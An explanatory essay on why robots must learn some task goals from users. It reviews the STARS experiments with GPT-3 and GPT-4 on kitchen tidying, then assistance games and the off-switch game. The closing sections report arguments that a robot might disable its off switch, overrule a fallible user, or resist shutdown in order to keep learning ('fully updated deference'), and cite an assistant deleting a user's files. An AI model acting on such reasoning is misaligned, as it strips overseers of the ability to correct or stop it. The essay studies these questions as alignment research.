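# Why some task goals can only come from the user: what a robot learner cannot get from a language model or from data

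## Task goals and the places a robot can learn them from

A robot tidying a kitchen has to put every object somewhere. Some households keep cereal in the cupboard and others in the pantry, and the robot can't tell from the box which this household does. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* to illustrate a goal that depends on whose kitchen it is.

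The robot lacks a task goal, which is the state of the world that should hold when the task is done, such as "the cereal is in the pantry and the pantry is closed". In *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, Wray, Taatgen and colleagues also count states that an agent has to maintain, so watching a space station for leaks has a goal just as picking up a block does. Control knowledge is knowing which actions to take, and when, to reach a goal, such as driving to the pantry, opening the door before reaching for the shelf, and closing it afterwards. A robot can have all of this knowledge and still not know what to do with the box. People often know the goal but lack the control knowledge, as when they can describe a solved puzzle without being able to solve it.

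"Tidy the kitchen" is underspecified, meaning that several outcomes would satisfy it but the speaker wants only some of them. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen instructions for testing robots, treats an instruction as ambiguous if, given what is in the room, at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. "Pour the coffee into a mug" is therefore clear when there is one mug on the counter and ambiguous when there is a ceramic one and a glass one. This definition covers more than missing goals, since it also includes gaps in control knowledge, such as whether to add a sauce slowly or all at once.

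In the last few years, large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on an enormous body of text, have become an obvious source of advice for robots. An LLM can answer "where does cereal go?" in a second, and the answer will usually be sensible. But the cupboard and the pantry are both sensible places, so a sensible answer may not be the one the user wants.

### What a human teacher used to supply

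In interactive task learning, an agent learns a new task from a person through instruction and dialogue while doing it. Before language models, robots in this field learned almost everything from the person. The learning is often incremental, and *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes the exchange as building a representation of the task that people can interpret.

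*Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Mohan and colleagues) describes Rosie, a robot system that relies heavily on its teacher. Rosie starts with a few primitive actions (picking up a block, putting it down, moving along a hallway), some simple spatial relations, and the knowledge that objects have colours, sizes and shapes. If someone tells it to "store the box in the pantry" and it doesn't know what "store" means, it opens a dialogue to learn the task. If it doesn't know what "red" means, it asks for examples of red things. Rosie has learned more than forty games and puzzles this way, along with simple cooking and delivery jobs.

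The teacher supplied the meanings of words, usually the goal, and sometimes the steps. Steps work better for a task like baking a four-layer cake, because most people can follow a recipe but few could work out how to make the cake from a description of it. Laird and colleagues point out, however, that an agent with only a procedure can't depart from it, and recovers badly from an interruption because it has no record of what each step is for. Goals carry over better to new situations. If somebody has left a chair in front of the pantry, the robot needs a different route, but the cereal still goes in the same place.

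In *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, Chai, Cakmak and Sidner imagine an elderly couple, the Smiths, who buy a robot called Mia. Mia arrives with general knowledge of household chores and can recognize the kinds of objects sold in shops. The Smiths still have to tell it that the waffle maker goes in the bottom cabinet next to the stove. They also have to explain that "grind the onion" means cutting it in half, putting the pieces in the blender and pressing the top button.

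In both lessons in that story, Mia lacked some information and Katie Smith provided it. A current language model can explain how to grind an onion, but which cabinet this couple keeps its waffle maker in can't be learned from text about other people's kitchens. Much of what teachers once had to spell out is now available elsewhere, so the interesting question is what they still have to teach.

The fewer goals a robot has to get from the user, the better. In *Learning Task Knowledge*, Salvucci, Laird and colleagues put the goal among the first things an agent has to learn about a task, and they count the agent's ability to ask for it as a strength of interactive learning. They also warn that training an agent burdens the user, and they advise against interaction for its own sake.

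### The other sources

Sensors supply the state of the room, for example that a mug is in the dish rack and the cupboard door is open. Planning, or search, supplies control knowledge. The robot tries sequences of actions in an internal model until one reaches the goal. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) compares human instruction, search and a language model as sources of knowledge, and finds that search yields no goals. Any search needs to be given a goal, because without one the robot cannot tell when the search is finished.

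A language model can suggest both goals and steps, but only for kitchens in general, so several recent designs use it as one source among others. *AdaptBot* (2025) gets a generic sequence of steps from the model, checks it against a structured store of facts about the particular kitchen, and asks a person for help only with errors that persist. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) describe a similar arrangement for a private robot chef, in which the language model provides common-sense knowledge, the robot's own memory gradually accumulates knowledge of its kitchen, and the human provides the purposes of the tasks. They add that the human may not know much about the kitchen or about how to prepare certain meals, in which case the robot has to get that knowledge some other way.

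The remaining source is data, which can be general or personal. General data is text or records about people at large, including a language model's training data, except any about this user. Personal data is a record of this user's past choices, demonstrations and earlier answers, and of how their home is arranged. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticizes older tidying methods for relying on common sense from large datasets, because people often have quirks that defy common sense. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) has the robot place objects by the user's organizational preferences, which it contrasts with "a universal notion of tidiness".

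A robot with the right personal data doesn't need to ask where the cereal goes. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, gives the robot a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. In a real home, the robot would have to get this information from somewhere, such as its own observations or an answer the user gave last week. That earlier answer is now personal data, so the difference between asking users and using data about them is partly a matter of when they gave the answer.

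The two also overlap in practice. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instructs a simulated household robot to search its memory when a task involves personalization, and to ask for clarification when a task depends on subjective preference, which words such as "favorite" and "my" can signal. A request for "my favorite mug" seems to fall under both rules.

### Three meanings of "only the user can supply it"

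Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a human user will "often be the only source of certain knowledge" about which outcomes suit a task. This is a claim about knowledge, qualified by "often". The looser phrase "only the user can supply it" can also mean two other things, and each of the three claims can be true or false independently of the others.

Sometimes only the user knows the goal. Suppose a robot has to put away a box of cereal, and last month the family moved its cereal from the cupboard to the pantry. Nobody wrote this down, and both doors are shut. The answer exists, but the robot has no access to it. Opening the pantry and finding five other boxes of cereal would work nearly as well as asking. Assistance games, formal models in which a machine serves a goal that only the person knows at the start, build in this lack of knowledge. Experiments can test how much the robot depends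 on the user by giving a system more data about the household, having it guess the goal, and counting how often its guess matches the user's answer. If they match often enough, the user was not the only source.

A couple who moved in this morning are in a different position, because their shelves are empty and neither of them has thought about where to keep the cereal. The robot asks, and one of them says "the pantry, I suppose". The pantry is now the right place only because that person picked it. A good enough predictor might have forecast the reply, but there was no settled preference before it was given. The relevant evidence for such cases is whether people have a preference before anyone asks, and whether they give the same answer a week later or when the options come in a different order.

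Suppose the robot could predict with near certainty that its owner would say to throw out the cracked teapot at the back of the shelf. Many people would still think the robot ought to ask, because the teapot is hers and only she is entitled to decide what happens to it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that teaches robots about a person's belongings through smart glasses, cites earlier work in which ownership limits what a robot may do with an object. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon begins from the observation that it can matter morally that an outcome resulted from someone's choice. If the robot throws out the teapot without asking, it owes the owner an apology, even though the result is the same as if she had thrown it out herself.

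What the robot may do with the teapot depends on property, consent and who has a say in a shared kitchen, and better prediction doesn't settle those questions. If the teapot belongs to a flatmate, the person giving the orders may have no right to decide either. An owner can also hand the decision over ("use your judgment about anything chipped"), and the robot may then act on its guess.

For most cereal boxes this matters little, because putting one on the wrong shelf wastes only a minute. It still matters for the argument, since a result showing that a model guesses storage places well is strong evidence about what only the user knows and almost none about what only the user may decide.

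### Missing facts and missing wishes

A robot that takes a mug from the table and puts it in the cupboard may have made either of two mistakes. It may have taken a dirty mug for a clean one, or it may have correctly judged the mug clean but been wrong about where the household wants clean mugs to go. A better camera could help it avoid the first mistake, because whether the mug is dirty is a fact about the mug. Where clean mugs should go depends on what the household wants, so the robot can't learn it from a picture of the mug, however sharp.

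The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from G. E. M. Anscombe that illustrates the difference between a description and a goal. A shopper carries a shopping list, and a detective following the shopper lists what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. "This mug is dirty" is like the detective's list because it should be corrected if it doesn't match the world, whereas "clean mugs go in the cupboard" is like the shopper's list because the mugs should be moved to match it.

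Facts about a user and the user's wishes are easy to confuse because a robot's record of a wish is itself a fact about that person. Hu and colleagues define "personalized object knowledge" as user-specific facts and preferences together, and one of their examples is an object's usual storage location. But a cup's usual place may not be where its owner wants it. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) deals only with facts. Where mugs, phones and keys end up depends partly on the residents' traits, so a robot searches better if it takes those traits into account. This data is personal, but it doesn't include where the residents want their things to be.

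Work on tidying robots mixes facts and wishes in the same way. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues tested a robot that could not distinguish a clean mug from a dirty one. To fix this, they gave the language model a few lines of background: dishes on the table or counter can be assumed dirty, bottles and cans can be assumed empty, and non-perishable food belongs in the pantry. The lines about dishes and bottles supply facts, but the line about food is a wish, which happens to answer the question about the cereal. If the robot does better with all these lines, that shows it was missing something, but not whether it was missing a fact or a wish.

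Ivanova and colleagues sort their 1,000 ambiguous instructions by the knowledge needed to resolve them. Human preferences account for 42%, common sense for 42.5% and safety for 15.5%. Which mug to use for coffee is a preference, and the robot should always ask. Using a toaster to toast bread is common sense, and knowing which plates can go in the microwave is a matter of safety. For common sense and safety, the robot should ask about as often as a person would, though an obvious question is easier to forgive when it concerns safety. The researchers generated the instructions with language models and then checked them by hand, so the percentages don't show how often real cooks leave a preference unstated.

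A robot does not need to learn every preference from the user. Ivanova and colleagues do not expect a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad; they expect anyone who prefers them unwashed to say so. Wanting them washed is still a preference, but nearly everyone shares it, so a robot that assumes it will seldom be wrong.

The question belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because a system that fills a gap in its instructions with a plausible goal can achieve that goal and still do the wrong thing. Kirk and colleagues made this connection in 2024 by listing alignment with the individual user's preferences and values among the requirements for a language model's suggestions.

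## The view that some goals can come only from the user

James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and John Laird, of the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, came to this view while working on a robot that could learn new tasks from a person's instructions. The person had to do a lot of talking, so the researchers had the robot get its goals from a language model instead and looked at what the person still had to do.

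Kirk and colleagues set four requirements for a suggestion that a language model gives a robot. The first three are that the robot can interpret the suggestion, match it to its surroundings and carry it out with its own body. A suggestion that mentions a cabinet fails the second requirement if the room has none, and one that takes two hands fails the third if the robot has only one. They call a suggestion that meets these three requirements viable. The fourth requirement is that the suggestion fit the preferences of the person the robot is working for. A viable suggestion that also meets this requirement is situationally relevant. A viable suggestion that would suit some user, though not necessarily this one, is reasonable.

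A robot can check by itself whether a goal is viable, because it has a parser, a camera and a record of which objects it can pick up. If the language model suggests putting the dish rack in the cupboard, the robot can look up whether it can lift the rack. But it can't look up whether this household wants its canned beans in the cupboard or the pantry. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, use the beans example to argue that it is "impossible for the LLM (alone) to provide responses that ensure a match" with what people prefer.

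Under this claim, a model that answers "pantry" may well be right, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. The word "alone" also allows for a model that gets information about the household from somewhere else.

The claim holds however good the language model is. Suppose 60% of households keep beans in the pantry and 40% in the cupboard, and the robot's only information is that it is holding a can of beans in a kitchen that has both. If it always chooses the pantry, it will be right in 60% of homes. No other rule can do better, because the robot has the same information in every home and no single answer suits both kinds of household. If 99% of households used the pantry, the same rule would be right 99% of the time and the robot would need to ask hardly anyone. The practical importance of the argument therefore depends on how much people differ and on what else the robot can find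 out about the home.

Kirk and colleagues also want a person to check the language model's suggestions, which can be unsafe, biased or unethical. A better model would need less of this checking, but the user would still have to say where the beans go.

The group's robot tries the model first and asks a person only when the model's answer isn't good enough. This works well when the robot can't parse the answer, but the robot has no such sign of a problem when a plausible answer is wrong for this household. Kirk and colleagues therefore say the robot has to anticipate that it will need to ask about preferences.

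### The first kitchen experiment

Before running any experiments, Kirk and colleagues rated the sources a robot could learn from. They rated human instruction well on everything except cost, since it takes a person's time and attention. They rated the language model well on breadth and cost, but gave it question marks for relevance and correctness.

They then put the robot in a simulated office kitchen with thirty objects. They had decided in advance where each object should go, and five doors and drawers had to end up closed, which made 35 goals in total. The language model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In every condition, a person named the task and its parts, such as clearing the table and unloading the dish rack. The conditions differed in where the robot got the rest of the information it needed.

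The robot got 19 of the 35 right, or 54%, when it took goals from GPT-3, found the steps by its own search and had no other help. It got all 35 right in every condition where a person could correct it. Teaching everything by hand took the person 757 words, compared with 360 when the robot could also use GPT-3 and a search deep enough to find the steps to any correct goal. In that last condition, the robot offered the person GPT-3's suggested goals one at a time, and after three rejections it asked the person to describe the goal.

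GPT-3 was much better at suggesting actions than goals. When the robot prompted it for an action, the first suggestion was right 96% of the time. When the robot prompted it for goals and used search for the rest, the user accepted only 13 of its 43 suggestions (30%).

The 30% figure overstates the contrast. GPT-3's suggestions for an object tended to be similar, so when the first was wrong, the person often had to reject the next two as well. Of the first suggestions for each object, 53% were relevant. Actions were also easier to get right because the robot asked for them only after it had a goal, which it included in the prompt. Once someone has said that the ketchup belongs in the refrigerator, the robot should open the refrigerator, whichever kitchen it is in.

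The failures also had less to do with user preferences than the headline figure suggests. Kirk and colleagues count 16 objects that the robot failed to tidy when nobody corrected it, and they give the cause for eight of them. In three cases, GPT-3's goal included closing a bin that had no lid. In three more, GPT-3 sent empty bottles and cans to the refrigerator because it had no information that they were empty. In the last two, the robot put things in the cupboard that should have gone in the pantry, and only these cases look like failures to know what the user wanted.

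GPT-3 suggested three goals for a ceramic plate on the table, and the user rejected each for a different reason. It first suggested putting the plate in the cupboard, but the plate might have been dirty, and the robot couldn't see dirt. It then suggested putting the plate in the dishwasher and turning the dishwasher on, but the user wanted to load everything before running it. Its last suggestion was a sink full of water, but the robot can't work a faucet. The user then had to spell out the goal, which was the plate in the dishwasher with the door closed. Of the three objections, wanting to load everything first comes closest to a pure preference, and nearly every household shares it.

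### How STARS works

In this kind of setup, the user spent much of their effort correcting suggestions that the robot could never have used. Kirk and colleagues built their next system, STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection), to handle such suggestions before the user sees them. They illustrate it with a mug in the dish rack.

The robot first writes a prompt with two worked examples from a mailroom, where one package belongs in a closet and another in Gary's office, followed by the new task and the fact that a mug is in the dish rack. GPT-3's most likely completion was that the mug should be in the dishwasher and the dishwasher turned on. This makes little sense, because the mug has just been washed.

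The search tree gives the robot more goals to choose from. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Wherever GPT-3 gives its chosen token a probability below 90%, the robot substitutes each alternative above 5% and has the model finish the sentence from there. After "the mug is in the", for example, "dish" had a probability of 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%, so the robot also collected sentences about the cupboard and a cabinet. It ended up with thirteen candidate goals for the mug.

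The robot then analyzes each candidate by mentally simulating the process of learning from the sentence, without moving anything. Nine of the thirteen candidates failed. The robot couldn't interpret a dishwasher that was "on" or a dish rack that was "tidy", and the word "started" wasn't in its vocabulary. There was no cabinet in the room, and the robot couldn't lift the dish rack into the cupboard. It could apply "empty" only to things that hold liquid, so it couldn't interpret an empty dish rack. The four remaining goals were the mug in the cupboard and the mug in the dishwasher, each with or without a closed door.

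The robot can repair some of the failures by sending the faulty goal back to GPT-3 with a short correction, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet.", and building a new tree from the reply. If the new goals are also faulty, it tries once more and then stops. The correction about the cabinet led GPT-3 to suggest a closed drawer as a goal. The correction that the robot could not lift the dish rack led it to suggest leaving the mug in the dish rack. These two additions gave the robot six viable goals for one mug.

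To select one, the robot gives GPT-4 a numbered list of the six candidates and asks for the number of the most reasonable. GPT-4 correctly chose the mug in the cupboard with the cupboard closed. The group's older method, which chose the sentence with the highest average probability, would have left the mug where it was. GPT-4 was better at judging where mugs usually belong, but it had no information about this user, so it could only pick what would suit most people.

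In the last step, the robot asks the user whether the goal is for the mug to be in the cupboard with the cupboard closed. If the user says no, the robot removes that goal from the list and has GPT-4 choose again. If the user rejects five goals, or the list runs out, the user has to describe the right one. The group uses the term "oversight" for this review of a goal before the robot acts on it. Once the robot has an approved goal, it plans the steps and stores what it has learned, so it doesn't have to ask about that mug again.

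### The results for three tasks

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on tidying 35 objects in a kitchen, putting away 15 groceries and clearing 12 things off an office desk. They scored the robot on where each object ended up and whether the doors and drawers it used were left closed. In the older method in the table, which comes from the first experiment, the robot fills in a prompt template and uses the most likely answers.

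| Task | Older method, no oversight | STARS, no oversight | STARS with oversight | User's words with oversight, older method | User's words with oversight, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% | 92 | 44 |
| Organize office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 184 | 60 |

The 100% figure is nearly true by definition. The user keeps saying no until the robot proposes the right goal, or states the goal outright, and the robot was physically able to carry out every goal in the experiment. With oversight, the older method also reached 100%, so STARS changed only the amount of work this took.

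In the kitchen, the user needed 76 words to name the task and its parts with either method. The older method required another 327 words, many of them in full descriptions of goals, while STARS required another 51, each a "yes" or a "no". Thirty-five of those were "yes", one for each object. With STARS, the user never had to describe a goal in the kitchen and had to do so only once in the office. However, STARS used more computing, because it put about three times as much text through the language models as the older method did.

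When the user set the same task a second time, "tidy kitchen" was enough, and the robot finished the job without asking anything or consulting a language model. The kitchen and the user's wishes had not changed. If the family had moved the cereal in the meantime, the robot would have put it in the old place.

Kirk and colleagues also ran STARS with parts removed. The search tree alone did not improve the score, and it lowered the score in the office, because it mostly gave the robot more unusable goals to choose from. In the kitchen, having GPT-4 choose from the unfiltered list scored even lower, at 40%. Analysis and repair produced the large gain there, raising the score from 50% to 77.5%. So most of STARS's improvement in the kitchen came from the robot's knowledge of its own vocabulary, surroundings and body.

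### Reasonable goals that were still wrong

More than 70% of GPT-3's suggestions for the kitchen weren't viable, and only 13% were situationally relevant. After STARS filtered the suggestions, every goal the robot acted on was at least reasonable. But the robot still failed to do what the user wanted with nine of the 40 items (35 objects and five doors), or 22.5%.

A shortage of good suggestions can't explain this, because STARS had found at least one goal that the user would accept for each of the 35 objects. The older method had done so for only 15. The robot couldn't tell which of its suggestions the user would accept, and GPT-4 couldn't always tell either. Letting GPT-4 choose raised the score from 78% to 94% for the groceries and from 64% to 93% in the office, but in the kitchen the score was 77.5% with or without it.

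Kirk and colleagues conclude that 77.5% was close to the best the robot could do in the kitchen without oversight or additional context, and that telling relevant goals from reasonable ones takes human input. This result is their strongest evidence, because a gap remained even after they had removed, as far as they could, the robot's difficulties with language, perception and grasping.

But the gap is evidence about preferences only if the reasonable goals were wrong because the user preferred something else, and the class of reasonable goals is broader than that. It includes sensible alternative locations, like the cupboard for the cereal. It also includes goals that leave a door open on furniture that might not have had one, and locations that seem fine only because the robot's senses are limited. A robot that puts a mug in the cupboard because it can't see the coffee stains inside has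 chosen a "reasonable" goal in this sense, though no household wants dirty mugs put away.

### What three sentences of context changed

Kirk and colleagues attributed the low kitchen score to missing context. They gave GPT-4 the three sentences of background about dirty dishes, empty bottles and food for the pantry, and had it choose again without a user reviewing the goals. The score rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so GPT-4 now got six of the nine missing goals right.

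Kirk and colleagues don't break the gain down by sentence, but their list of objects gives a rough idea of how much came from the wish about the pantry and how much from the two facts. The pantry sentence applies to four foods (cereal, Pop-Tarts, granola bars and crackers). Even if it also got the pantry door closed, it would account for only five goals, so it probably can't explain all six. The other two sentences apply to nine objects (five dishes and utensils that needed washing, and four bottles and cans).

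The repeated runs provide more evidence. Over ten runs without the added context, the robot got between 30 and 32 of the 40 right, and Kirk and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the same missing context. The robot moved the mug from the counter to the sink in some runs and to the cupboard in others, because nothing in its information favored either.

So the 22.5% overstates how much the robot depended on the user to learn what the user wanted. Some of the missing knowledge could only have come from the person who decided where the crackers go, but some was visible on the dishes.

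The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. Kirk and colleagues say that what to do with dishes on the table reflects the user's preferences, and they are partly right. If nobody can tell whether a mug is clean, washing it anyway is a decision about which mistake is worse, and a household that has to carry its water might decide differently from one with a dishwasher. But the decision comes up only because the robot can't see the mug properly. Better perception would make this preference irrelevant, but it wouldn't help with the crackers.

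The people who had chosen the correct answers wrote the three sentences after studying what went wrong, so the result does not show that a language model can manage without the user. In effect, the user still provided the information, but about whole classes of objects at once. The sentences contain 23 words and recovered six of the nine missing goals, while the yes-or-no review took 51 words and recovered all nine. Kirk and colleagues plan to let users give such context directly. TidyBot, another tidying robot, has a language model summarize a few of a person's answers for the same purpose.

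The result supports the view's claim that the robot needed something no general source had given it, but weakens the claims that what it needed was always a preference and that the user has to supply it one object at a time.

### One invented user, and models from 2022 and 2023

The researchers, not a real household, decided where everything belonged in these experiments. In the kitchen, they assigned five objects to each of seven destinations. Mugs from the dish rack go in the cupboard, crackers go in the pantry, and the corkscrew goes straight into the drawer because people don't usually wash one after using it. Kirk and colleagues designed STARS for users who differ from one another, but they assumed a single user with consistent preferences to keep the scoring simple.

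The 77.5% therefore measures how well the system agreed with one plan for one kitchen. The same robot would have scored higher in a household with more ordinary habits and lower in an eccentric one. The 94.4% for groceries may be largely due to eight of the fifteen items, including the yogurt, the cheese and the eggs, belonging in the refrigerator, where most people would look for them. To find out how often a robot needs to ask about preferences, somebody would have to run it in many homes, or at least for many users with different wishes. Without that, the experiments don't show how much people differ, which determines how often a good guess will be right.

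The experiments were also small and took place entirely in simulation. Kirk and colleagues report one run for each condition, except for STARS without oversight, which they ran ten times. Those ten runs gave similar results, partly because the robot sent GPT-3 the same prompt every time it saw a given object in a given place. Scores might have varied more if the user had phrased the task differently or the researchers had chosen other examples for the prompt. The researchers also note that the objects and their names are typical of American and other Western kitchens.

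The figures are also dated. Kirk and colleagues posted the first version of the STARS paper in June 2023 and the last revision in February 2024. They used GPT-3 to generate goals even though GPT-4 was available, because GPT-4 didn't provide the token probabilities that the search tree needs. The share of unusable suggestions is probably the most outdated figure, since it depends so heavily on how well a model follows a format and uses a description of the room. The cereal problem doesn't depend on the model in such an obvious way, though tests of newer models on individual preferences are better evidence about it than anything from 2023.

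The group has since moved on to broader questions. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) examines processes and representations that recur across many designs for intelligent systems, and how they apply to agents built on language models. Lindes and Skiker focus more narrowly on a robot chef, which would remember the person's preferences for menus and serving as it learned them. It could also ask the person to confirm a new fact or course of action from a language model before acting on it. They mention a newer simulated household robot at the Center for Integrated Cognition, but as of 2025 that work was unpublished and the group had done little to connect the robot to a language model.

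## The view that a machine should stay unsure of the goal and ask

Suppose a robot puts the crackers in the cupboard when the family wanted them in the pantry. Nothing it does looks like a mistake. If it checks the result against its goal, the check passes, because the crackers are where the goal specified. Only the family can tell that the goal was wrong, and they may not notice until someone looks for the crackers.

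The error can also last. STARS stored the goals its user approved so that it never had to ask twice. A robot that stored its own wrong guess in the same way would put every later box of crackers in the cupboard. More skill makes this worse, because the robot would reliably repeat the mistake and have fewer accidents, such as dropping the box, that might lead someone to check on it.

A misplaced box does little harm, but the same kind of mistake can do more harm in other systems. An earlier, since-replaced version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives an example. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. This does leave the desktop clean, and an assistant with wider access to the computer could do more damage.

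People are bad at stating goals carefully. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley therefore propose building machines that never treat a stated goal as final. Such a machine aims to do what the person wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats what the person says and does as evidence.

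### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this proposal into a formal model, the original assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The players are a human and a robot. On every turn, both see the state of the world, each chooses an action, and each sees what the other chose. A reward function then scores the turn based on the state, the two actions and θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a prior, meaning a probability for each value θ might have. Both players receive the same score, computed from the true θ, and try to maximize the total.

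In the kitchen, θ could be "cupboard" or "pantry", and the robot might start by giving the pantry a probability of 60%. It does well only if the crackers end up where the family wants them, so it has a reason to find out before choosing a shelf, even if nobody programmed it to be curious. Asking a question or watching the family unpack the shopping is useful because either can change which shelf it should pick. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, to act as well as possible, the robot needs to keep track of only the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ.

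The robot's objective is always to get the human the highest reward, and only its estimate of how to do that changes. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it learns that the person values coffee, but it doesn't start seeking coffee for itself.

The shared score also gives the human a reason to teach, which earlier methods left out. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. The method assumes that the person acts as well as possible and pays no attention to the program. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they don't stop to show where they keep the spare beans.

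Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human gets a better result by teaching the robot what she values. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

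*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve these games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human again taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off. But these solutions describe ideal play. The best pair of strategies in the 2016 model is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and a family with a new robot hasn't agreed with it on what their actions will mean.

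### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to a machine that a person may want to stop. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. STARS deferred in much the same way when it asked its user to confirm a goal.

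Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a user who judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

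| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a user who judges correctly | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The advantage of deferring to the user shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, because the user would have less to veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof uses the same reasoning as a standard theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. In practice, whether to ask also depends on how much of the user's time a question takes.

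The result also requires the user's veto to depend on what she wants. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled. A robot that takes its goal for granted also gains nothing, since being switched off gives it no information about the goal and only stops it from finishing. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to resist even without a survival instinct.

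In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. A robot that is more unsure than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A kitchen robot with no idea where anything goes would accept correction readily, but it would suggest putting the eggs in the cutlery drawer.

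### Users who make mistakes

Deferring is worth less if the user sometimes judges wrongly. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. If she is right only 60% of the time, deferring is also worth 2. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only if the user is more likely than the robot to be right, so a robot that is 95% sure should overrule a user who is right 90% of the time.

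Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also consider a user who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot then does better by deferring if it is unsure enough and the user's decisions follow her interests closely enough.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is good or bad that an agent unsure of its goal treats being shut down as evidence about its reward. This seems reasonable for a machine whose only job is to be helpful. But it is alarming to someone who wants the off switch to work when everything else has failed, because the machine weighs the command against its own estimate of the reward.

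The user might misspeak or misunderstand the question about the crackers, but she is still far more likely than the robot to be right about where her family keeps its food. If data about the household made the robot's guesses more reliable than her answers, then under the model the robot should rely on its guesses.

### Machines that have finished learning

The last row of the table is the basis of the best-known objection, "fully updated deference". According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, a machine that is unsure of its goal may have a better option than deferring. It can avoid being shut down, gather all the evidence it can about what people want, and then act on what it has learned. It then no longer has a reason to defer, and a machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

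Suppose the robot in the off-switch game can disable its switch, find out from other evidence whether the action is worth +10 or −10, and then decide whether to act. This option is worth 6, the same as deferring to a user who never errs and more than the 5 from deferring to one who is wrong a tenth of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the user's decision is the only source of information about the goal, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

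It doesn't help to design the machine to assume that it can't learn people's goals by watching them. The machine defers to people because it treats their actions as evidence of the true goal, which means it can also learn the goal from those actions. If it didn't treat them as evidence, it would have no reason to defer.

How worrying this is depends on whether the machine learns the right answer. If a month of watching teaches a robot where everything goes, it should stop asking. The Arbital entry accepts the same point on a larger scale. If anyone could specify a starting uncertainty that reliably turned into true human values once the machine had enough data, building a machine with that uncertainty would solve alignment. But the entry argues that nobody knows how to specify one, so people need to be able to correct a machine that has finished learning and is wrong.

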